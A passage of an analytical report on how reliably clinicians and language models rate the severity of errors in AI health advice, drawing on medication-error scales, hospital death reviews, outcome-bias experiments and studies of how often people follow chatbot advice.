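The obvious objection to leaving harm out is that a plain count of errors treats them all alike. Forgetting to offer a leaflet on back exercises counts the same as telling someone with crushing chest pain to lie down and rest. A developer could halve its assistant's error count by fixing only minor errors like the missing leaflet.

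Supporters of grading can reply that graders can use points and bands to show which errors matter more without predicting an injury. A physician can deduct 10 points for missing an emergency and 2 for using jargon, and a panel can separate necessary advice from advice that is merely appropriate.

Farrow and colleagues asked clinicians whether a planted error could change the patient's diagnosis or management, because harm itself is hard to assess without a full history. Two clinicians reviewed each of 117 pairs of answers, and clinicians said yes in 80.3% of the reviews. The two agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, and on 84% when the error was a plainly wrong fact or instruction.

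They agreed much less about errors that only made an answer more persuasive. One answer about hair transplants supported a correct statistic with an invented source. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's management, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to accept treatment. Their question leaves out injury, but answering it still requires guessing what the patient will do.

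Points may also bring severity back in, because the importance of some criteria depends largely on how much harm the advice could do if followed. Suppose an assistant tells someone to take two tablets a day when the correct dose is one. Few physicians would deduct 10 points if the tablets were vitamin B, but many probably would if they were warfarin. The assistant has doubled the dose in both cases, so the larger deduction can only reflect what the extra tablet might do.

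Other points, such as those for clear wording or following instructions, have little to do with injury. The total therefore mixes severity with usefulness and doesn't show how much of each it contains. Points for good advice can also offset points lost for dangerous advice. If the invented warfarin list offered another 20 points for tips on exercise, posture and sleep, an answer that gave them all and still recommended ibuprofen would score 0.30 (13 out of 44) instead of −0.29, with the same risk of a bleed.

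Still, setting the points in advance has advantages over rating the harm of each answer. Physicians who set them before seeing an answer can't be swayed by a bad outcome, and the same list applies to every AI system. But if the points are going to include severity, it would be better to record it separately on a defined scale, next to a judgement of whether the advice met the standard. Reviewers could then agree that the ibuprofen answer is wrong even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

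## Do reviewers agree on severity?

Reviewers usually agree on how bad a recorded injury was. They tend to agree less when they have to imagine the injury, and least when they have to judge whether it would have happened anyway. Every way of rating advice, except the one that leaves out harm, depends on at least one of these judgements.

### Forty scales for one job

*Measuring the Severity of Prescribing Errors* (Garfield, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 107 studies that counted prescribing errors in hospitals. Only 57% of the studies rated severity, and between them they used 40 different scales. Thirty of the scales (75%) rated potential harm rather than actual harm. Twenty-three of the 40 had no information on whether reviewers agreed with each other.

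In their review, Garfield and colleagues found only two scales with acceptable reliability and validity: a shortened version of the NCC MERP index, and Dean and Barber's scale from 0 to 10. They acknowledge a possible source of bias, because one of them devised the second scale.

Potential harm appears to be harder to rate than actual harm. On one older scale, assessors reached kappas of 0.67 to 0.89 for actual harm but only 0.32 to 0.37 for potential harm. These figures come from separate studies with different assessors, so some of the gap may be due to the people and not the task.

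Klopotowska and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because their two pairs of reviewers made several kinds of judgement about the same older patients. The pairs agreed closely on how severe an injury was (kappa 0.85), much less on whether it was preventable (0.38), and hardly at all on whether the medicine had caused it (0.19). The reviewers rated severity on a scale that describes five levels for each type of event, and Klopotowska and colleagues think these explicit descriptions made the ratings less subjective.

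Explicit descriptions would probably help reviewers of AI advice too, but only once they have decided which injury to rate.

### Fewer levels, more agreement

The standard NCC MERP index has nine categories. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, 101 users of an American error-reporting system sorted 27 written scenarios into these categories, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74.

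But the merged version puts temporary harm, harm that lengthens a hospital stay, and harm that requires life-saving treatment into a single category. Some of the extra agreement therefore comes from dropping a distinction that matters a great deal when weighting errors by severity.

Written scenarios are also tidier than hospital records. When pharmacists and physicians applied the index to 30 errors from patients' charts, the kappa for their agreement was below 0.4.

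American hospitals also commonly use the Harm Scale from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal agency. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports surveys of hospital safety managers, who rated nine scenarios. Kappa was 0.51 for one version of the scale and 0.47 for the next. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of the managers chose the same score. Experienced managers agreed a little more, with a kappa of 0.58 for the newer version. The managers mostly had trouble distinguishing neighbouring levels, such as moderate and severe harm.

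Nurses seem to find the task at least as hard. *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system* (Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston, 2015) found relatively poor agreement among nurses who used AHRQ's definitions. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) reported an overall kappa of only 0.21 among 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals who were given nine scenarios.

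The nurses' answers varied most when the consequences were unclear. For surgery on the wrong body part, 203 nurses chose the worst category, which covers errors that may have contributed to a death. For a mislabelled specimen, 103 chose that category, 66 chose severe harm and 110 chose moderate harm. Lee and colleagues blame the variation on a lack of training in harm assessment. Nearly all the nurses had received safety training, but only 40 had discussed cases as part of it.

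Training may not fully explain the disagreement. A mislabelled specimen is like bad advice in that it hurts nobody until someone acts on it. One nurse may have imagined a repeated blood test and another an operation on the wrong patient, and both outcomes are realistic.

### Agreement inside a panel and outside it

Experts on a panel can agree with each other about severity and still disagree with other raters. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, asked seven Finnish experts to rate 47 errors with potassium, a high-risk medicine in intensive care. Head nurses had already classified the harm from each error. The experts reached consensus on 42 of the 47 errors (89%), but their rating matched the nurses' on only 25, with a kappa of 0.34.

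The 89% is also less impressive than it sounds. Kurttila and colleagues merged the experts' eight levels into four before checking for consensus, and the top merged level covered everything from permanent harm to death. Consensus normally required at least 70% of the experts, or five of the seven, to choose the same level. But a narrow spread of scores also counted as consensus, and on five of the 42 errors only four experts had chosen the same level.

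Kurttila and colleagues' panel gave 25 of 47 potassium errors the same severity rating as the nurses had, and rated 13 higher and six lower. The nurses had recorded the harm from the other three as unknown. Kurttila and colleagues say the panel rated most of the errors higher, and conclude that potassium errors may be more serious than hospitals report. Their own list supports a weaker claim, that the panel rated errors higher more often than lower.

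Training can help reviewers agree much more closely, even on potential harm. Before *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of prescribing errors in children, pharmacists practised on the same patient records and met to discuss their differences. Their kappas for potential severity were at least 0.76 after this training and 1.0 a year later.

But the pharmacists were learning to match their most experienced colleague, whose ratings served as the standard. A team at another hospital could train just as carefully and learn a different standard.

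In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three pairs of reviewers judged whether patients' bad outcomes were due to the care they received. Agreement within pairs (kappa) was 0.14 to 0.33 at first and 0.62 to 0.76 after they rated the cases again. Klopotowska and colleagues point out that discussion improves agreement within a pair of reviewers but not between pairs. The first figures are therefore a better guide to how well a new pair would agree.

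If two AI developers each train their own panel, both could accurately report a kappa of 0.9, but their severity scores might still not be comparable. It would be safer for one panel to rate both systems, or for both panels to rate some of the same answers so that anyone can see how much the panels' scores differ.

### Would the patient have lived?

Some of the best evidence on judging what would have happened otherwise comes from reviews of hospital deaths. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used two sets of records in which several doctors had independently reviewed many of the same deaths.

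The British set covered 191 patients over 65 admitted to hospital with breathing problems, with 653 reviews of their notes by 22 senior doctors. The American set covered 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals in the 1990s, with 383 reviews by 13 physicians. It excluded patients who were admitted for palliative care or had advanced cancer, and it included an unusually large share of deaths in which something might have gone wrong.

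The reviewers had at least a day of training and used a form to work through the notes before giving a verdict. They rated whether the death was preventable on a five-point scale, from "definitely" to "definitely not", and estimated the probability that it could have been prevented, from 0 to 100%.

The two scales gave similar results, with the five-point answers accounting for about three-quarters of the variation in the percentages. The percentages were no more reliable, so the finer scale brought no gain in precision. The table shows where the variation in the ratings came from:

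| Source of variation | UK, five-point scale | UK, percentage | US, five-point scale | US, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences between deaths | 27% | 27% | 23% | 22% |
| Some reviewers being stricter than others | 14% | 9% | 17% | 7% |
| Everything else | 58% | 64% | 60% | 71% |

The first row shows the reliability of a single review. If only one doctor reviews each British death, 27% of the variation in the results reflects how preventable the deaths were, and the other 73% is noise.

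Most of the noise is in the last row. Some comes from doctors who would give a different answer on a different day, and some from doctors who disagree about a particular patient even though they are equally strict in general. No doctor reviewed the same notes twice, so we can't separate the two. Either way, teaching everyone to be equally strict wouldn't help much. On the British five-point scale, it would raise the reliability of a single review only from 0.27 to about 0.32.

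The noise also changes the number of deaths that appear preventable. In each country, reviewers rated the death as probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of reviews. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how an average reviewer would rate each death without the noise. By that estimate, under 1% of deaths fell into those two categories.

Noise spreads the ratings out. In the British set, the middle half of the percentages ran from 3% to 28% before the correction and from 7% to 18% after it, while the median barely moved, from 10% to 11%. A death that most doctors would put at 11% will occasionally be reviewed by one who says 60%, and a simple count then includes it as preventable. The corrected figure is still only an estimate of doctors' opinions, so it doesn't show how many patients would have lived.

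This is probably the closest existing test of what reviewers of AI advice have to do. Reviewers of deaths have to imagine better care and decide whether the patient would have survived, while reviewers of AI advice have to imagine somebody following the advice. If they compare that with what would have happened without the advice, they have to imagine a second course of events as well. The doctors also had advantages that reviewers of AI advice often lack, including the patient's notes and a known outcome.

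However, deaths in hospital may be unusually difficult to judge. An elderly patient with lung disease may have several conditions that could have killed them, while the choice between ibuprofen and paracetamol for someone on warfarin is fairly simple. Ratings of AI advice may therefore be more reliable than 0.27, but that figure shows that experienced doctors with training and a careful form can still produce very noisy ratings.

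### How many reviewers are enough?

The usual remedy for noise is to average several reviewers. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of that average:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer, k is the number of reviewers and R is the reliability of their average. For the British deaths, r is 0.27, so R is 2.7 / 3.43, or 0.79, with 10 reviewers and 2.97 / 3.70, or 0.80, with 11. We therefore need 11 reviewers to reach the usual target of 0.8. With the American r of 0.23, we need 14.

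Dean and Barber needed only four judges to reach the same target for medication errors. By the formula, each judge must have had a reliability of at least 0.50.

Somewhat fewer reviewers are needed if the same people rate every case, because a strict reviewer then raises all the scores by about the same amount, which doesn't affect the ranking. On the British five-point scale, nine reviewers would be enough.

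The formula works only if reviewers make independent mistakes that cancel out. If all 11 share an exaggerated fear of a particular drug, their average will be very reliable but wrong.

Few AI evaluations could afford to have 11 physicians make each judgement. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each action in NOHARM, which took 12,747 ratings. With 11 physicians per action, they would have needed 46,739. Nobody has shown that these actions were as hard to judge as the British deaths, but if they were, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.53.

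The problem is less serious when comparing whole systems. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues note that a hospital's average can be fairly precise with fewer reviews per death, because much of the noise cancels out across deaths. Similarly, noisy ratings of several hundred answers may show that one AI system is safer than another, as long as the reviewers don't favour either. The same ratings are a much weaker basis for deciding whether one particular answer was dangerous.

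### Easy sets of cases and hard ones

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases, so it depends on how much the cases differ as well as on the judges. The higher reliability in Dean and Barber's study therefore doesn't show that their judges were better than the doctors who reviewed deaths.

Suppose judges rate errors from 0 to 10, and noise contributes a variance of 6 to their ratings. If the errors range from harmless to lethal, differences between them might also contribute a variance of 6. One judge then has a reliability of 0.5, and four judges together reach 0.8. Now suppose the same judges rate only errors of middling severity, which contribute a variance of 1.5. The reliability of one judge falls to 0.2, and it takes 16 judges to reach 0.8, even though the judges are as careful as before.

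The two kinds of study differ roughly in how much their cases vary. The errors on the University of Bath's form, which also tested Dean and Barber's scale, varied widely in severity, whereas most of the deaths were near the bottom of the preventability scale.

The same effect helps explain an apparent contradiction in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*. Nine clinicians used AHRQ's Harm Scale to rate 400 cases of eight types, including falls, infections and medication errors. Overall kappa was only 0.51, and agreement on the severity of the medication cases was fair. Yet averaging the ratings of more than two raters was projected to give a reliability of 0.85.

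Both results can be right. Kappa counts only exact agreement on the severity level, while the projected reliability mostly reflects whether raters ranked the cases similarly. The cases differed a lot, which makes them easier to rank. The clinicians agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm.

Researchers should therefore measure reliability on AI answers like the ones they want to score. If most of a system's answers are harmless or only slightly wrong, reviewers will have trouble telling them apart. Adding some obviously lethal answers to the test would make the reviewers look more reliable without making them any better at judging the ordinary ones.

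### What the figures from AI evaluations measure

High percentage agreement is common in this field, but it can mean very little. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement.

In another set of 335 cases, the doctors and the study team agreed less often (69.0%), but kappa was higher, at 0.37. The doctors often saw harm where the team saw only substandard care.

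Wu and colleagues report that their physicians were concordant on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions in NOHARM. They counted three ratings as concordant if all were within two points of each other on the nine-point scale. By this rule, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 are concordant even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm from omitting the action.

Any three physicians who all rate an action from 7 to 9, or all rate it from 1 to 3, are concordant by definition. The 95.5% is good evidence that the physicians agreed on what a doctor should and shouldn't do, but it doesn't show that they agreed on how much harm a mistake would cause.

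In 84% of cases, the three physicians' ratings were within one point of each other. If each physician had chosen 7, 8 or 9 at random, this would have happened about 56% of the time. The comparison is rough, since physicians who all favour one score would match more often by chance, but it suggests at least some real agreement on severity. However, ratings of 8, 8 and 9 count as near-perfect agreement even though the physicians disagree about whether the harm is moderate or severe.

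Requiring all three physicians to agree on a severe rating makes false alarms rare, but it also means that some severe errors are rated moderate. Suppose the physicians judge independently and each recognises a truly severe error 80% of the time. All three will recognise it only 51% of the time, so about half of the severe errors will be rated moderate. If each physician wrongly calls a moderate error severe 20% of the time, all three will do so in fewer than 1% of cases.

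They also tested the AI system that grades answers for NOHARM, using 1,410 labels from three physicians. The average kappa between the grader and the physicians was 0.804, slightly higher than the 0.784 among the physicians. But these labels record only whether an answer covered a particular action fully, partly or not at all. The severity comes from the physicians' earlier ratings. The result therefore shows that the grader can match an answer to a list of actions, not that it can judge harm.

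Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) directly measured agreement on severity in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. To test whether AI models repeat bad suggestions from clinicians, they wrote 259 plausible but mistaken next steps for 61 published hospital cases. One clinician rated the potential harm of each step on WHO's five levels, and a second independently rated 114 of them.

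The two ratings matched for 78.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.716. Weighted kappa was 0.805, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels. Both kappas are much higher than the 0.32 to 0.37 for potential harm on the older hospital scale, so clinicians can agree fairly well about injuries they have to imagine.

However, the conditions favoured agreement, because each item was a single action, the first clinician had the full published case, and the steps ranged from harmless to potentially fatal. Whole chatbot answers are probably harder to rate. The seven medication experts who judged Bing's answers about drugs agreed at only about 0.2 on a similar measure. HealthBench's physicians often disagreed too, even about whether an answer met a criterion.

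Lopez and colleagues settled disagreements by using the more severe rating, while Wu and colleagues lower a severe rating that isn't unanimous. An error that one clinician calls severe and another calls moderate counts as severe under the first rule and moderate under the second. Two evaluations could therefore report different rates of severe harm even if their clinicians gave the same ratings.

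### Language models as harm raters

AI models can rate far more answers than physicians can, but their ratings also vary by model. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five language models each scored 2,849 answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 on each of seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy.

The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. The strictest model, Gemma 3, gave an average score of 0.158, more than twice the 0.072 from the most lenient, Ministral. Yet these two had the highest correlation. They broadly agreed on which answers were worse but not on how bad they were. Ministral had also written all the answers, which may partly explain its leniency.

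Even these modest correlations may overstate agreement, because here too a varied set makes raters look more reliable. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa calculated the correlations across all seven kinds of harm at once, and the average score was 0.168 for false information but only 0.011 for privacy. If two models both score false information higher than privacy, their scores will correlate somewhat even if they disagree about which answers contain false information.

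The models also used the scale differently. One used only seven different values, and the three most common made up 98.5% of its scores. Another used 28 different values. A fixed cut-off for "critical" harm (0.4 in this study) therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

They also cite a study by Nasser in which each language model scored consistently, but there was almost no agreement between models on absolute scores (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.042). A model that gives the same score every time is repeating its own judgement, which is not enough to show that the score is reliable.

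Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa handle the differences by taking the median of the five scores, so one model's unusually high or low score can't determine the result. This is sensible, but it doesn't help if most of the models make the same mistake. All five were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and stronger models may agree more closely.

Evaluations with a single AI judge lack even this protection. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's finding that about one in five ChatGPT health conversations was high-risk depends on what one model rated as high-risk, and a stricter or more lenient judge could have produced a very different share. Their comparison of scores with and without the user's history is more reliable, because the same model judged both versions, so its general strictness affected both.

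## Do severity ratings match what happens to patients?

The members of a panel can all agree and still be wrong about which errors injure people. To check their ratings, researchers need some errors with known outcomes. They mix these with other errors, ask judges to rate the potential harm of each without seeing the outcomes, and then compare the ratings with the known outcomes.

Researchers rarely check severity ratings against what happens to patients. Garfield and colleagues found 40 severity scales, of which only five had any evidence of validity. In all five cases, the evidence came from comparing ratings with patient outcomes.

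### Sixteen errors with known outcomes

Dean and Barber tested their scale from 0 to 10 by asking 30 health professionals from four British hospitals to score 50 errors, 16 of which had known outcomes. According to Garfield and colleagues, the results showed a clear relationship between potential and actual harm. In *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors* (2023), Franklin, Assunção-Costa and colleagues repeated the exercise with doctors, nurses and pharmacists in Brazil, whose scores largely agreed with the 16 known outcomes. In the Bath study, judges gave percentages, and the result was similar for 15 known outcomes.

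For the NCC MERP index, ratings of potential harm matched actual harm 74% of the time. The match rose to 81–84% when researchers merged the nine categories into six. As with agreement between raters, some of that gain comes from having fewer categories.

In a study of prescribing in British intensive care units, Ridley and colleagues reported no relationship between potential harm and apparent actual harm.

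Their ratings may still have been good. Patients in intensive care are so ill that it is hard to tell whether a drug made them worse. Staff may also catch the most dangerous errors, which would hide the relationship even if every rating were perfect. Suppose a ward makes 100 dangerous errors, each of which would injure half the patients it reached, and staff intercept 90 of them. Ten reach patients and five people are injured. The ward also makes 100 minor errors, each with a 5% chance of causing an injury, and nobody intercepts any, so about five more people are injured. A researcher comparing ratings with injuries would conclude that severity makes no difference.

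### Why the test is easy to pass

The positive results are weaker evidence than they seem, because known outcomes tend to come from cases that somebody thought worth writing up. Most people with medical training could rate a fatal overdose as more severe than a late dose of antibiotics. A harder test would use only errors of moderate severity.

Franklin and colleagues describe all 16 of their known outcomes as harmful. The comparison therefore can't show whether judges overrate errors that turn out to be harmless, because it includes none. The scores for the other 34 errors don't affect the result, so a panel could give every one of them a 9 and still pass.

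Ranking errors correctly by severity is also much easier than predicting how often they cause harm. Suppose a panel gives three errors scores of 2, 5 and 8, and the patients suffered mild, moderate and severe injuries. The panel passes the test whether the error it scored 8 injures half the patients it reaches or one in 5,000. Each known case is a single patient, usually one researchers heard about because something went wrong, so the test doesn't provide the injury rate needed to calculate expected harm.

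Ratings may not match the rater's own predictions. In *Appropriateness of Care*, published by RAND, eight physicians rated how appropriate endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery, was for 45 kinds of patient. They also estimated the chance of outcomes such as a stroke within a year, with and without surgery. The researchers then used each physician's estimates to calculate how appropriate the operation ought to be. The calculated and direct ratings had a significant positive correlation for only two of the eight. One reason was that the physicians expected seriously ill patients to do badly with or without the operation.

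NOHARM measures severity with ratings like these, but a physician who rates an action 1 may not have a particular injury rate in mind.

### Two scales for the same infusion errors

Another way to test ratings without knowing the outcomes is to compare two scales. If both predict harm well, they should at least broadly agree.

In *A comparison of two methods of assessing the potential clinical importance*, Fahmy, Garfield and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of rating the severity of 155 errors in intravenous drips at 16 English hospital sites. At each site, two members of staff, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, agreed on a category from the reworded NCC MERP index. Two other nurses and two other pharmacists then scored written descriptions of the errors on Dean and Barber's scale, without seeing the categories.

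At first sight the scales agree. The local staff put 88% of the errors in category C, unlikely to cause harm, and the four judges' average scores made 89% minor. But the scales mostly picked out different errors as the worrying ones:

| | Minor (below 3) | Moderate (3 to 7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category C: unlikely to cause harm | 127 | 10 | 137 |
| Category D or E: likely to need monitoring or cause temporary harm | 11 | 7 | 18 |
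| Total | 138 | 17 | 155 |

At least one scale placed 28 errors above the lowest level, but both scales did so for only seven of them. (These counts fit the paper's totals, although one of its sentences implies six shared errors instead of seven.) The scales agreed on 86% of the errors, but about 80% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa was 0.32. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.36.

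The two methods in the Bath study agreed almost perfectly, but the same people used both, the researchers averaged their scores, and the errors were much more varied than those Fahmy and colleagues studied. In the Fahmy study, different people used each scale, and no error scored above 4.75 out of 10. The errors differed so little that small disagreements were enough to reorder them.

Local staff, unlike the judges, also knew the patient and the ward, so they could tell when an unusual dose was right for that person. They had to rate the most likely outcome, while a judge using the scale from 0 to 10 could give some weight to a rare but serious one. Fahmy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the scales or the people caused the mismatch.

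Noise alone could explain much of the disagreement between the two scales. If each set of ratings had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between them would be about 0.5 even if both scales measured exactly the same thing. Noise also limits a rating's correlation with the patient's outcome, which normally can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. A single review of a hospital death has a reliability of 0.27, so the limit is about 0.52.

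The Bath result is probably a good guide for a large panel rating a very mixed set of errors, but the infusion study seems closer to the case of one or two reviewers rating mostly harmless AI answers.

### How often potential harm becomes actual harm

Some of the best data on how often dangerous errors injure patients come from Boston hospitals in the 1990s. In *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events*, Bates, Boyle and colleagues (1995) reported 530 medication errors in the records of 379 admissions. About half involved a missing dose. Five errors injured a patient, and the researchers classed another 35 as potential adverse drug events, meaning they could have caused an injury but didn't.

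*Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), a larger study of 4,031 admissions over six months, found 247 injuries from drugs, 28% of them preventable, and 194 potential adverse drug events. A companion paper, *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995), traced the preventable injuries and potential events to 334 errors.

The share of errors that led to injury depends heavily on which errors go into the count:

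| What the researchers counted | Number | Led to injury | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medication errors, smaller study | 530 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Events that did or could have caused injury, smaller study | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Errors that did or could have caused injury, larger study | 334 | 87 | 26% |
| The same errors, leaving out those that staff intercepted | 243 | 87 | 36% |

A reader could accurately quote 0.9% to show that medication errors are mostly harmless, or 36% to show that dangerous ones often hurt people. An AI developer reporting how often its "potentially harmful" answers caused injury could choose between similar figures, so it should say what it counted.

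The larger percentages don't show that the reviewers were good at spotting dangerous errors, though. Any error that injured someone counted as dangerous automatically, and the reviewers judged only the rest. Even an error that looked trivial would have counted if it had hurt a patient, so we can't tell from the percentages how many injuries the reviewers would have failed to foresee. The percentages may also be too high, because harmless errors are easier to miss than ones that make a patient ill.

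Hospital staff caught 48% of the errors that doctors made when ordering a drug, but only 2% of those that nurses made when giving it, because by then almost nobody was left to notice. A person who takes tablets at home after reading an AI answer also has few people around to notice a mistake, so the 48% rate probably overestimates how often errors in AI advice would be caught.

*Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (Elliott, Camacho and colleagues, 2018) explains why hospital researchers don't get better figures by recording each error, rating it, and waiting to see what happens. Once they have spotted an error, it would be unethical to let it reach the patient. Such a study would also need an impractically large number of patients and a long follow-up.

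Reviewers of AI conversations have an unusual advantage because they often read a conversation weeks later, when the user has already taken the tablets or decided not to. They can then contact the user without letting an avoidable injury happen, provided that they warn anyone who is still at risk. They would still need a large number of cases.

### Where the national death figures come from

News reports about medication errors often list a huge number of errors beside a number of deaths, as if the errors caused the deaths. In *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020) estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, that 66 million of them are potentially clinically significant, and that avoidable drug injuries cause or contribute to 1,708 deaths.

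Elliott and colleagues estimated the 1,708 deaths separately from the 66 million potentially significant errors, so the ratio of one death per 39,000 errors doesn't measure how often such errors lead to death. They found so little evidence linking errors to harm that they used studies of patients with drug injuries instead, and counted the injuries that reviewers had judged definitely avoidable.

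The estimate for hospital patients rests on thin evidence. In a study of 3,695 hospital stays, a drug injury contributed to 14 deaths. Reviewers judged 6.4% of all the drug injuries definitely avoidable, so Elliott and colleagues assumed that 6.4% of the deaths were too, which comes to 0.9 of a death. Scaled up to all of England, that becomes 1,081 deaths a year, well over half of the total.

The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of "avoidable". In the 2018 report, the highest scenario included injuries that were only probably avoidable, and the number of deaths rose to 22,303, about 13 times as many. Whether an injury was avoidable is one of the judgments reviewers agree on least.

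The figures still help reviewers decide which advice to examine. According to the 2018 report, bleeding in the stomach or gut was involved in half of the deaths from drug reactions that began outside hospital. Painkillers like ibuprofen and drugs that prevent clotting together caused more than a third of the hospital admissions for avoidable reactions. A reviewer therefore has reason to worry about the ibuprofen answer, although neither figure gives the risk for one person with a sore back.

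Some models do convert errors directly into injuries, but this requires an estimate of how often errors cause harm. In *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals' Guidelines*, Jones, Franklin and colleagues (2021) modelled whether clearer instructions for nurses would save money. They took the chance that an undetected error does no harm from a study of infusions in which staff had rated 217 of 240 errors as harmless. Fahmy and colleagues' errors apparently came from the same study.

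This gives 90%, but it is a share of staff ratings of what would probably happen, not of patients who came to no harm. The staff thought nearly all of the other 23 errors would need extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm, and expected only about one to cause temporary harm. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that there are few data on actual consequences, and also ran the model with 75% and 99%, which correspond to 25% and 1% of errors causing harm.

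If an AI company estimated injuries by multiplying the number of its answers rated "severe" by a rate from such a model, both numbers might be based only on opinion. It is worth checking whether a conversion rate came from observing patients.

### How knowing the outcome changes the rating

Knowing how a case ended can affect a reviewer's rating. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured this effect. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They split the versions at random into two sets and gave them to 112 anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study.

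The anaesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Taking the outcome into account can be reasonable, because a case summary leaves things out. A permanent injury, for example, might suggest that a patient went without oxygen for longer than the summary implies. But Caplan and colleagues had invented half of the outcomes, so in those versions the outcome held no information about the care. The reviewers couldn't have known this, which is a good reason not to tell reviewers the outcome.

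Caplan and colleagues' reviewers graded care, not potential harm, but the same thing could easily happen with severity ratings. Suppose a panel reads the ibuprofen answer and learns that the user had a fatal bleed. The panel will probably be tempted to rate the answer as more dangerous than it otherwise would. If somebody picked the conversation at random, the death is some evidence that the risk is higher than the panel thought. But it is almost no evidence if the conversation reached the panel because the user died, since the panel would never have seen the thousands of similar conversations that ended without a bleed.

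Hiding the outcome prevents this. It also makes the known-outcome test meaningful, because judges who knew which patients had died could match the outcomes perfectly by copying them.

Most reviewers of AI advice can't know what happened to the patient, so they can't rate the advice more harshly because the patient was injured or more leniently because the patient escaped harm. There are exceptions, such as evaluations built from published hospital cases. The clinician who rated the mistaken next steps for Lopez and colleagues had the full published case, which may have included the patient's outcome.

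The cost of this accidental blinding is that nobody finds out when the reviewers are wrong.

Part of the check doesn't require following any users. Reviewers could estimate the risk of injury from drug combinations already studied in large populations, without seeing the published figures. If a panel put the risk of a major bleed in the warfarin case at one in 20, its estimate would be about 40 times the figure from the British records. A few dozen such questions would show whether the panel's estimates are usually too high or only too high for certain drugs. They would test the panel's medical knowledge, but not its guesses about whether anyone takes the tablets.

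## How often is advice followed, and what would have happened without it?

Researchers have measured how often people follow advice by asking them what they would do, asking them later what they did, and checking records. The results differ a lot, partly because these methods measure different things.

### What people say they would do

An early study, *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018), rated the harm of the actions people chose rather than of the answers they received. The 54 participants read scenarios, such as having a headache while on a blood thinner and wanting to know what to take for it. They questioned Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words, then said what they would do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause, allowing for the possibility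 that the person would repeat it.

Participants chose an action in 168 of 394 tasks. The judges thought 49 of these actions (29%) could cause harm, including 27 (16%) that could be fatal.

Rating the user's action catches dangers that a reviewer of the assistant's text would miss. One participant had to find out whether ginseng was safe with Coumadin, a brand of warfarin. They asked Alexa to define each word, got two reasonable definitions and decided the combination was safe. The judges rated that decision potentially fatal. Another participant asked Siri how many drinks they could have while taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that they could drink until then. Of 44 harmful cases, Bickmore and colleagues attributed 13 to the assistant alone, 20 to the user alone and 11 to both.

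Their counts also show how much the harm rate depends on whether people get an answer they can use:

| Assistant | Tasks | Tasks ending in an action | Potentially harmful actions | Share of tasks | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 21% | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 16% | 35% |
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 1% | 18% |

Siri led to the largest number of potentially harmful actions, but only because it gave people something to act on more often. Alexa looks very safe per task because participants rarely got anything useful from it.

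These rates are now only of historical interest, since the assistants are long out of date and the researchers wrote the scenarios to be risky. The study also had no group that decided without an assistant, and some participants might have taken ginseng with warfarin anyway.

### What people say they did

A more recent trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed health, 73.0% said they had.

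The 73% figure is much higher than the 30% uptake in the invented warfarin calculation. Using 73% instead would raise the expected harm of the ibuprofen answer from 0.058 to 0.14, which is still below the 0.27 for vinegar on a rash.

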